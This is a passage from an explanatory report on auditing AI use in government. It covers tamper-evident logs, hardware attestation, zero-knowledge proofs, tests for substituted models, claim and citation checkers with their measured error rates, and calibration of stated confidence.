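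A Merkle tree ties many records to a single code, which the operator can then lodge with someone else. Suppose the layer produces eight records in an hour. The operator proceeds as follows, where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by":

1. It hashes each record, which gives h₁ to h₈.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and so on up to h₇₈.
3. It does the same with the four results, which gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈.
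4. It hashes these two together to get the root.
5. It signs the root and sends it to an outside witness, such as the national archive, which adds the time and its own signature and keeps a copy.

The witness sees only the root, so it learns nothing about the briefings.

If the heating briefing is record 3, the operator can prove that the tree includes it by giving an auditor the record and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor then calculates:

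h₃ = H(record 3)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the witness's copy, the record was in the tree when the witness signed. The other seven records stay private. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so proving that one record is in a tree of about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) takes twenty hashes, or 640 bytes.

Suppose an official replaces the old eligibility rule in record 3 with the new one. This changes h₃, and therefore h₃₄, h₁₂₃₄ and the root, so the root no longer matches the witness's copy. Deleting the record would also change the root.

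*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recommends logs like this for AI agents. The idea comes from certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. As such a log grows, each new root also needs a short proof that it extends the previous one. Without that proof, an operator could keep two histories and show each auditor a different one. An operator that submits its root every hour can still rewrite the latest hour of entries.

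Some designs use a blockchain, a ledger that several parties maintain jointly. In *Sovereign-by-Design A Reference Architecture for AI and Blockchain Enabled Systems*, Esposito, Marchesi and colleagues (2026) consider a blockchain essential to digital sovereignty, although they would record only selected events on it and accept that it does not replace audits. Within a single government, a witnessed log seems to offer much the same protection with a simpler system. A blockchain is easier to justify when several governments share an audit layer and none trusts another to run the log.

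Secret material needs separate treatment. Young and colleagues' design puts what anyone may see, such as the verdict, in one tree and sensitive evidence in another, and a single hash binds the two. A court could later confirm that nobody had changed the sensitive evidence, even though the public had never seen it.

None of this shows that a record was true when the operator made it. If a supplier's system reports one model while running another, the log will contain the wrong name even though it is properly signed and witnessed. For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander rank witnessed logs below records made inside attested hardware when they grade an auditor's evidence.

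### Attested hardware

Attestation is a signed report from the hardware about which program is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. When a program starts there, the chip hashes the software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The agency sends its prompt only if this hash matches that of the program it approved. If the approved program also checks a hash of the model's weights, the numbers set by training, the report covers the model as well. The program can then sign each record with a key that exists only inside the sealed area, which ties the heating briefing to one model.

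The encryption slows models somewhat. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for the company Confidential.ai, ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their throughput, but standard software lost 30–40%. Much of the gap arises because encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction that the main processor sends to the graphics chip. One step of their test program needed about 181 instructions. Under protection, the step was 2.4 times slower when the instructions were sent separately, but only 4% slower when they were bundled together.

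*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protection added 21–30% to response times on an older Nvidia chip, the H100. The two studies used different software and models, so the newer chip may not explain the difference. Even a 30% increase would barely delay a ministerial briefing, though it could add noticeably to the bill for a busy public chatbot. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation itself takes.

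With attestation, the agency has to trust the chipmaker instead of the supplier. In both studies the chipmakers were Intel and Nvidia, so a government outside the United States would still depend on American companies. As noze points out, Nvidia's own description of the H100's protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which whoever runs the data centre is well placed to attempt. A program can also behave differently from what its name suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and no warning to users. Attesting the package would not have revealed this.

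Knowing which model ran is mainly useful if someone has tested that model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) proposes running the tests inside trusted hardware too, so users can verify that they are using the model that passed. The supplier and the auditor don't have to trust each other, because the model's weights and the test questions can both be kept secret.

### Proofs and replays

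A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Software then expresses the model's calculation as a large set of equations, and the supplier produces a proof that the output satisfies them for those weights and that prompt. The proof includes responses to random challenges, and a supplier that had cheated on a step would almost certainly fail them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check a proof in milliseconds to seconds. Producing one takes much longer because it must cover every intermediate number in the calculation.

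In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues still considered such proofs impractical for live services, but the proofs have since become much faster. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved complete answers at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small version of Google's Gemma 3. At the slower rate, proving a two-page briefing of about 1,300 tokens would take 15 minutes, a delay the heating department could accept. But both models are small, with 124 million and 270 million parameters, and would write a poor briefing.

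In August 2026 the company Attestable reported 53 tokens a second on a single H100 for Gemma 4, a far more capable model with 31 billion parameters. According to noze, the system rounded the main multiplications to 8-bit integers and could handle up to 16,000 tokens at once. A prompt with several long evaluations might not fit within that limit. Attestable had not named its proof system by 12 August, and a government would want its own cryptographers to examine the method before relying on it.

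An operator that holds a copy of the model has a cheaper option. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method called Token-DiFR, which replays an output with the same random numbers. For each possible next token *i*, the model computes a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and selects the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

A number known as the seed determines the noise. Given the seed, the operator can recompute the totals and measure the gap δ between the token it would have chosen and the one in the supplier's output:

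δ = z(operator's token) − z(supplier's token)

The gap is zero if the tokens match. Suppose the operator's copy gives "households" the highest total, 8.31, but the briefing has "homes", which has a total of 8.29. A gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding. If the total for "homes" were 5.10 and similar gaps kept appearing, a different model or different settings would be a better explanation.

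In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a full model from one whose weights the supplier had compressed to 4 bits to save money. It was less reliable at detecting a slight change in sampling temperature when honest suppliers used different chips. Replaying an answer is faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

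The method suits open-weight models, which anyone can download. For a closed commercial model, the supplier would have to give the operator the weights or run the replay itself. If the supplier ran the replay, the operator would again depend on the supplier's word.

### Testing for a substituted model

A customer who cannot get attestation, a proof or the weights can still test the service from outside. Suppliers have a financial motive to substitute a cheaper model, whose answers may look much the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. It used a fingerprint method, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and 11 services failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service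 and about 37% through the resellers.

A ministry with a direct contract is unlikely to face a rate close to this, because these resellers mainly serve people who find the official services too expensive or cannot use them in their region. The finding is more relevant to a consultant or small software firm that buys model access through an intermediary and sells the result to government.

Newer tests look accurate in trials. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint. Across 16 services, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have been profitable for a supplier and raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agency that tested an honest supplier every week would wrongly accuse it about nine times a year.

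Honest suppliers also change settings, which alters the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its test gave an average substitution estimate of 0.53 for a different model but 0.04 for the same model at a slightly different temperature. Lower numerical precision was harder to classify. The test could barely tell two precision levels apart for one model but separated them perfectly for another.

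A supplier could also swap the model for only a few requests. If it does so for 5% of them, a batch of 100 test questions will contain about five substitute answers, which are easy to miss in an average. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give, since a legitimate change of settings tends to shift the whole batch. Once an auditor has found a mismatch, the method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) can help identify the substitute by comparing it with the fingerprints of likely candidates.

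These tests describe a service over a period, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a pass says nothing certain about later requests. A fingerprint match also supports a charge of substitution without proving it. The heating record should therefore state how the operator knows which model ran:

| Basis for the model's name | What the supplier must provide | What the operator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
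| Supplier's log | The log | The supplier |
| Outside test | Ordinary access | That real requests get the same model as test questions |
| Replay | The weights, the settings and the seed | Its own copy of the model and software |
| Attestation | A service on trusted hardware | The chipmaker and the data centre's physical security |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof with each output | The proof system and the software that implements it |

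### Authentic records that cover only part

A record can be authentic and still leave out most of what a reader assumes it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with measurements from Certisyn, a company that hashes public web pages to detect changes. Its register covered 3,413 addresses, which the company had observed 4,734 times. Certisyn excluded 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. Each hash was correct, and a witness could have signed it, but it covered only the beginning of the page.

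In the same data, 294 of the 298 pages whose content changed between observations kept exactly the same length, so comparing lengths would have missed nearly 99% of the changes. These figures come from one company's work on web pages, and the rates for AI logs may be quite different. But AI logs can have the same cut-off problem. If a logging system saves only the first part of a long prompt, the hash of that part will be valid even when the eligibility rules come after the cut.

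Ghanem and Al-Bander would attach a statement of scope to every important record, giving whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it excluded and why. For the heating briefing this might read "complete; all requests through the department's assistant on that day; excludes two attachments over the size limit and any work in other tools". If a record lacked this statement, they would use it to support conclusions only about what was observed.

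The most important limitation may be that the log excludes other tools. Deloitte's bad footnotes came from tasks outside the AI use that DEWR had approved, so even a complete log of the approved tools would not have covered them. An operator could look for such gaps by comparing the number of briefings that reach ministers with the number of records in the log.

### Documents that the search left out

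A record of the retrieved documents shows what the model was given. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that officials also need a right to audit "negative provenance", meaning what the system found and then left out. Niu compares this to the court of Tang-dynasty China, where the eunuchs who handled the emperor's documents gained power by deciding which reports arrived first. A report of famine that came after the emperor had approved a military campaign could not affect the decision, even though nobody had falsified anything.

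Search tools similarly limit what the model sees, typically by scoring documents on how closely they match the question and passing on only the top few. Suppose the heating department has a second, more critical evaluation of the grant, which ranks eleventh when the limit is ten. The briefing could then cite every source accurately and still give the minister a one-sided picture.

Niu proposes that the system attach an evidence bundle to each important output. The bundle would list separately the material that entered the prompt, the documents the search found but excluded, and the passages the system cut for length. Each exclusion would have a standard code, such as "redundant", "wrong jurisdiction" or "too old". The bundle could describe an excluded document by its date, subject and scores without revealing its text. The operator would also keep the query, the thresholds and the version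 of the document index, none of which requires access to the model's internals.

Ministers won't read such a list, and a single exclusion usually means little, because every search leaves out nearly all the documents available. The bundles would be more useful in large numbers. An auditor with two hundred of them could check whether critical evaluations are excluded as "too old" more often than favourable ones of the same age.

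Niu does not test the proposal. The bundle lists only candidates that the search found, so it might omit an evaluation that describes heating grants as "fuel poverty transfers". To find that evaluation, the auditor would have to run differently worded searches on the saved index.

### What content labels add

The records described so far stay inside government, and the public sees only the finished document. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes a standard for labels that travel with a file. Each label is a signed record containing a hash of the content and statements about the file, such as which tool produced it and how it was edited. A ministry could label the PDF of a report, and a reader's software could then confirm that the ministry had signed it and that nobody had changed it since. The label could also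 disclose that AI drafted the text.

This would help people recognise forged government documents. It would not have exposed the invented books in the welfare report, because that report came from Deloitte and could have carried a valid label. A label also doesn't normally include the prompt, the retrieved passages or the verdict on each claim, although it could link to a record that does.

Labels also work less well for text than for photographs, because people often copy words without the file. A missing label is therefore little evidence of where a text came from. The aide who condenses the heating briefing to half a page would probably lose the label along with the warnings. A record number printed beside the recommendation is cruder but more likely to survive copying and pasting, and the minister's office could use it to look up the original.

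## Checking claims against their sources

A good record shows which passages reached the model, but someone still has to compare them with what the model wrote. This comparison was a single stage in the heating example, but it has five steps.

### One sentence, five steps

Suppose a briefing on home insulation says, "The scheme reached 20,000 homes last year and cut the average recipient's energy bill by 15% (Energy Regulator, 2025)." This invented sentence can pass any step of the check against its source and still fail the next.

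| Step | How the sentence could pass | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text | The checker separates the number of homes from the effect on bills | The link leads to an error page |
| Open the source | The link opens a review by the regulator | It is the 2023 review, and the regulator published none in 2025 |
| Confirm that it exists | The regulator's website lists a 2025 review with this title | The review gives 15% only for homes with solid walls |
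| Find the claim in it | The review gives 15% for the average recipient | The regulator later cut the figure to 9%, because the winter had been mild |
| Test the source | Other studies also find about 15% | Bills fell by 12% in homes outside the scheme too, and the briefing leaves this out |

Mistakes in splitting a sentence into claims affect every later step. If the checker treats the sentence as a single claim, it may accept the 15% because the source confirms the 20,000 homes. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that tests the parts of a claim separately and accepts the claim only if the parts hold. On summaries of news articles, it correctly judged 15 claims that one of its component models had got wrong alone. Eight of these depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. The same strictness caused errors on claims from Wikipedia, where the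 checker accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the single model, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or required a trivial detail that the source lacked.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences, because splitting them into claims introduces errors, and fails a sentence if any part of it fails. A splitting program can also drop a claim, leaving it unchecked. The human test of *GANDR* (2026), a tool that audits legal answers, could not have detected dropped claims, because the graders saw only the claims the tool had split out. An operator could expose such gaps by highlighting any text that belongs to no claim.

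A source that won't open needs a different verdict from one that doesn't support the claim. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, marks paywalls and dead links as "error" and uses "not supported" only for sources that someone has read.

### What a program can settle

Ordinary code can check most quotations and sums. To check a quotation, a program searches the source for the same words, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. This search would have caught the made-up court quotation in Deloitte's welfare report.

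For sums, the program needs a rule on rounding. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), models judging claims about statistical tables often marked sound ones false over minor rounding. A simple rule accepts a figure if the source's value rounds to it:

|stated value − source value| ≤ half a unit of the last digit stated

A source value of 14.7% therefore supports a claim of "15%", because the two differ by less than 0.5 percentage points, but a value of 14.2% does not. Comparing numbers can still produce many false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson's rule caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

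Checking that a reference exists takes more work, because no database lists everything. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test set of genuine and faulty references, with faults ranging from dead identifiers to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without searching, caught 92% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 16% of the genuine ones. GPT-5.1, with up to five searches per reference, caught 97% but wrongly flagged 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although genuine papers are routinely missing from one database or another. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

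*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a system that checks references in stages. The system extracts each reference from the document and looks for it among references it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web, and it turns to scholarly databases only if the web search is inconclusive. In a test on references from real manuscripts, it caught 444 of 467 faulty ones (95.1%) and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine ones (5.2%).

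The same test shows that results from clean data can be misleading. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in a set built from clean database entries, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts. The system in *CiteAudit* also checks only that a cited work exists and that its details are correct, not whether the work supports the claim.

### Two audits of the scientific literature

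Existence checks can cover millions of papers. The *Lancet* letter on invented biomedical references came from a Columbia University team that had audited 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team's program used the identifier given in each reference to fetch the official record, then compared the record with the reference. Mismatches went through further filters and then a search of four databases, including Google Scholar.

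Of 97.1 million verified references, 4,046 appeared in none of the databases, and the team judged them fabricated. That is only one in 24,000, but the share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The program's precision was 91%, so roughly one flag in eleven was wrong.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before language models, rather than deciding which individual references were fake. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

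For PubMed Central, the biomedical archive that both teams examined, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice what the Columbia team found in more than three years. Different methods probably explain much of the gap. The Columbia check started from a claimed identifier, so it would tend to miss an invented reference without one. The larger estimate may include references that failed to match for some new reason unrelated to AI. An audit layer must show an official which footnote is wrong, so it has to work more like the Columbia program, and officials should expect it to miss some.

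Both audits also leave out most of what a ministry cites. Zhao and colleagues removed references that did not look academic, and they note that factual claims in a policy memo have nothing comparable to a citation index. A government would have to build an index of its own evaluations, statistics and legal texts, and keep false entries out of it. Google Scholar already contains a growing number of entries for papers that seem to exist only as citations in other papers.

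### Where judgement begins

Deciding whether a source supports a claim means reading both. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a report that cites a calculus textbook for the claim that the Taylor series, a way of approximating mathematical functions, is a finite sum. The link works and the book covers the Taylor series, but it defines the series as an infinite sum. In their test report, deliberately filled with errors, 98.4% of the links worked but only 18.4% of the citations supported the claim.

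*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of medical answers that quote clinical guidelines, distinguishes claims that overstate their source from claims that add something the source doesn't mention. If the regulator's review says bills "may have" fallen, "cut bills" is an overstatement. If the review doesn't discuss health, "and improved recipients' health" is an addition. An official can usually fix an overstatement by rewording it, but must find another source for an addition or delete it.

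A source that does not mention a claim neither supports nor contradicts it. *LLMpedia* (2026) compares model-written encyclopedia articles with outside evidence. Its human expert and its model judge disagreed most about whether evidence refuted a claim or failed to mention it. "Contradicted" and "not found" should therefore be separate verdicts, because only the first gives an official reason to think the claim is false.

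Fairness and omission are harder to check, because the fault may not lie in any one claim. A briefing can report a scheme's savings accurately, so that every claim passes, and still leave out that the evaluation had no comparison group. To catch this, someone has to read the evaluation with the minister's decision in mind and look for anything else in it that could change that decision.

People agree less about this kind of question than about whether a source supports a claim. The two human evaluators in *DEER* agreed closely on support. When Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked experts to rank whole research reports by quality, the experts agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The audit layer can reasonably give a verdict on support, but it should publish comments on fairness under the reviewer's name, since another reviewer might well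 disagree.

### DeepTRACE

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined many of these checks in *DeepTRACE*, an audit of nine public AI search and research services. They started from 16 kinds of failure that users had identified in an earlier study. They asked each service 303 questions, 168 on debated subjects and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Browser scripts collected the answers, the citations and the text of the sources.

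A model, GPT-5 by default, split each answer into statements. The software then built two grids, each with a row per statement and a column per source. A tick in the citation grid means the statement cites the source. A tick in the support grid means the model judged that the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. The last column below gives the eight measures for the paper's example, an answer with seven statements, five sources, seven citations and ten ticks in the support grid.

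| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | On a debated question, the answer lacks points for or points against | No |
| Overconfident answer | The answer is one-sided and scores 5 out of 5 for confidence | No |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question ÷ all statements | 6/7 |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the answer never cites ÷ listed sources | 0/5 |
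| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 1/6 |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that cover every supported statement ÷ listed sources | 3/5 |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations | 4/7 |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations ÷ ticks in the support grid | 4/10 |

An answer can do well on one measure and badly on another. If its only citation is correct, its citation accuracy is 100%, even if everything else in the answer is unsupported.

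The results below date from 27 August 2025.

| Service | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
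| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

Longer source lists did not mean better-supported answers. YouChat's research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but never cited two-thirds of them. Three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any of the listed sources. Overconfidence was less of a problem, at under 20% for every service in the table.

Suppliers have updated their models since then, so the ranking is out of date. Some of the figures are also doubtful. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in its table. Perplexity's results are hard to reconcile. More than half of its citations were accurate, yet its sources supported under 3% of its relevant statements. Both could be true if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements the model had classed as irrelevant, but that would cast doubt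 on the classification.

The support grid also depends on the accuracy of the model that fills it in. GPT-5 made about 80,000 of these judgements. Human annotators made 100 of the same kind, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with the model's, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate. They accept that this limits the audit but say manual checking would have cost too much. An operator could use the eight measures as they stand, but would need to know more about the checking model's errors.

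### How often support checkers are wrong

LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark, contains 29,320 claims, each with a document and a human verdict on whether the document supports it. The benchmark ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they catch and the share of supported claims they accept. Guessing scores 50%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported 79.5% for their checker, which combines three models and matches the best published result. It caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18.1% of supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the checker, but they have released its verdict on every claim, so others can check the score.

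Scores varied widely with the material. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions from specialists, the leading systems all scored about 60%, not far above guessing. Technical briefings may be more like this set than like news summaries.

Results for legal citations are also mixed. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of faulty citations in one dataset and 82.0% in another, with false-alarm rates of 13.1% and 14.4% respectively. The paper suggests that lawyers' briefs often state narrower points than court opinions do, which would make a mismatch easier to see.

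Support checkers often err by being too strict. In the test by Leung and colleagues, eight model judges caught most of the planted errors, including about 86% of the subtlest, but rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that supported their claims. The price per verdict varied 49-fold and did not predict accuracy. The test used a single report full of deliberate errors, so the rates for ordinary documents could be quite different.

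Other studies found much closer agreement with people. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), on Chinese legal reports, and between 0.79 and 0.88 in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), on AI search answers. For *GANDR* it was only 0.28. The tool and its human graders often agreed that a claim lacked support but chose different labels for the fault. Their labels matched in 45.8% of cases, while the two humans' labels matched in 88.5%. Because results vary so widely, an operator cannot adopt an error rate from someone else's test and will have to measure its own on government documents.

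### What 93 flags mean for the officials who clear them

Suppose a support checker catches 90% of faulty claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, which is better than any checker above with published error rates. It examines 1,000 claims, as many as in 25 briefings the length of the heating one, and 50 of them are faulty.

faulty claims flagged = 50 × 0.90 = 45

sound claims flagged = 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

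all flags = 45 + 47.5 = 92.5

share of flags that are right = 45 ÷ 92.5 ≈ 49%

The checker gives the right verdict on about 95% of all claims, but it passes five faulty ones, and fewer than half of its 93 flags point to a real fault. Sound claims outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces as many flags as the real faults do.

The next table applies measured rates to the same 1,000 claims. The tests used different material, so the rows are not a ranking.

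| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Flags that are right | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 5% | 93 | 49% | 5 |
| Existence: staged system (Shi and colleagues) | 95.1% | 5.2% | 97 | 49% | 2 |
| Existence: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Kim and colleagues) | 91.6% | 16.1% | 199 | 23% | 4 |
| Support: three models combined (Hobbs and Hinson) | 77.2% | 18.1% | 211 | 18% | 11 |
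| Support: GPT-5.4 on its harder legal dataset (*Is this Citation on Point?*) | 59.8% | 13.1% | 154 | 19% | 20 |

Officials would need more than nine hours to review the 93 flags at six minutes each, and about half of that time would go to claims with nothing wrong. The 211 flags would take 21 hours, and more than four in five would be false alarms. Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a checker is usable depends largely on its false-alarm rate, because people have to review every flag.

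This problem gets worse as the model makes fewer errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims are faulty, the checker in the example flags 9 of them along with about 50 sound ones, so only 15% of its flags are right. An official who has cleared six false alarms in a row will probably look less carefully at the seventh flag. The false-alarm rate therefore has to fall as the models improve.

Organisations that screen references already use flags like these. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that a machine-learning conference used software to screen 700,000 citations, of which 9,000 were sent for manual checking. The journal *Nature* also manually checked the 100 publications that another tool had rated most suspicious out of more than 4,000. Of these, 65 had at least one reference that seemed not to exist, 22 had genuine references, and 13 remained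 unclear, some because they cited regional journals in other languages.

Officials will also make mistakes when they clear flags. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then reviewed verdicts and evidence proposed by a series of increasingly capable AI agents, and after four rounds their accuracy had reached 90.9%. Some of that gain may have come from the agents improving and from the specialists seeing the evidence more than once. The result still supports sending officials the evidence with each flag, as in the heating example.

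An operator could let some claims through without review. When two of the models in Hobbs and Hinson's system both rated a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. Only a fifth of the claims met this condition, and models can miss the same errors.

The five missed faults are spread across 25 briefings, so up to one briefing in five would contain an unflagged fault. The layer should therefore mark unflagged claims "no problem found" rather than "verified".

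### Claims the layer should decline to score

Sometimes good sources disagree. Huang and colleagues point out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so their checker searches beyond the citation, summarises the documents it finds and queries them with follow-up questions. A search like this can reveal a dispute but not always settle it. If respectable studies put the saving on bills at both 5% and 15%, the layer can check the statement "the regulator estimates 15%" and note the other estimate. It should not rule on which is right, not least because doing so would give whoever controls the operator power over what counts as accurate. The layer should treat a claim as disputed only if there is published evidence on both sides, since otherwise anyone could put an inconvenient fact beyond checking by objecting to it.

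The layer should also leave forecasts and value judgements unscored. Hobbs and Hinson's product lists both in its reports without a verdict. The layer can still check that a forecast comes from the source named, that it uses current data and that its figures add up, and it can store the forecast until the outcome is known. No source can show that a heating grant is "a fair use of public money". If the briefing calls the grant fair because most of the money goes to the poorest households, the layer should check where the money goes and let the minister decide whether the grant is fair.

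A checker who isn't allowed to open a classified source cannot tell a supported claim from an invented one, so the verdict should be "not checked", since "unsupported" would be misleading. Staff with clearance could follow the same steps on a secure network and release the verdict without the passage. They would often be unable to test whether the source itself is right, because an intelligence report may be the only evidence of what it describes. None of the tests above used classified documents, so their error rates may not apply to checks of classified sources.

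Some facts, such as the heating department's take-up figure, exist only in the agency's own files. If the operator can rerun the database query, it can confirm that the briefing reports the result correctly. To find out whether staff entered the data correctly, it has to go back to the application forms or the applicants. The operator should therefore give the verdict "matches the agency's records" and not call the figure true until someone has checked a sample of cases.

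These exemptions create a loophole. A drafter who cannot support "the scheme works" can instead write "the scheme represents good value", which nobody scores because it is a judgement. Kim and colleagues deal with a similar problem by reporting each tool's error rates alongside its coverage, the share of references on which it gives a verdict, so that a tool cannot look better by skipping hard references. An operator could publish the share of each agency's claims that are scored and investigate any agency where that share starts to fall.

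## Checking how uncertainty is stated

A briefing can state a forecast, or any other claim that no source can settle, as firmly as a figure copied from an official table. Suppose a briefing contains 30 well-documented facts, all correct, and 10 guesses, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average, 36 of the 40 claims will be true, so the supplier can fairly advertise 90% accuracy. A minister who applies that figure to every claim will trust the guesses far too much, and the minister's decision may well depend on one of them.

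### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual reliability. To measure it, an operator groups past claims by stated confidence and calculates what share of each group was true. If a system made 100 claims at 90% confidence and 70 were true, it was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, also takes account of how well a system separates true claims from false ones:

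Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better. For the 100 claims above:

at 90%: [70 × (0.9 − 1)² + 30 × (0.9 − 0)²] ÷ 100 = (0.7 + 24.3) ÷ 100 = 0.25

at 70%: [70 × (0.7 − 1)² + 30 × (0.7 − 0)²] ÷ 100 = (6.3 + 14.7) ÷ 100 = 0.21

Nearly all of the first score comes from the 30 false claims. A system that gave every claim a 50% chance of being true would also score 0.25, so the overconfident system did no better on this measure, even though 70% of its claims were true.

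A system that states 70% confidence in every claim closes the calibration gap completely, but it doesn't help a reviewer find the 30 false claims. Suppose a better system states 90% confidence in 60 of the claims, of which 54 are true, and 40% confidence in the other 40, of which 16 are true. It is just as well calibrated, and 70 claims are still true, but its Brier score falls to 0.15. A reviewer with half an hour would know to start with the 40 doubtful claims. An operator therefore needs both the calibration gap and the Brier score, because a system can close the gap by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim.

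### Where a confidence figure can come from

Most briefings contain no probabilities, so the operator has to obtain them some other way.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | Ordinary use | The figure it states matches how often it is right |
| Read token probabilities | Probabilities from the supplier | Uncertainty about the next word reflects uncertainty about the fact |
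| Compare repeated answers (semantic entropy) | Ordinary use, several times per claim | Wrong answers vary from one run to the next |
| Set a threshold from past outputs (conformal methods) | A confidence score from any method, plus past outputs with verdicts | New outputs resemble the past ones |

The easiest method is for the application to tell the model to attach a confidence percentage to each claim, but the model produces that percentage by the same word prediction as the rest of the text. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100% and were overconfident. More capable models did better, though still not well.

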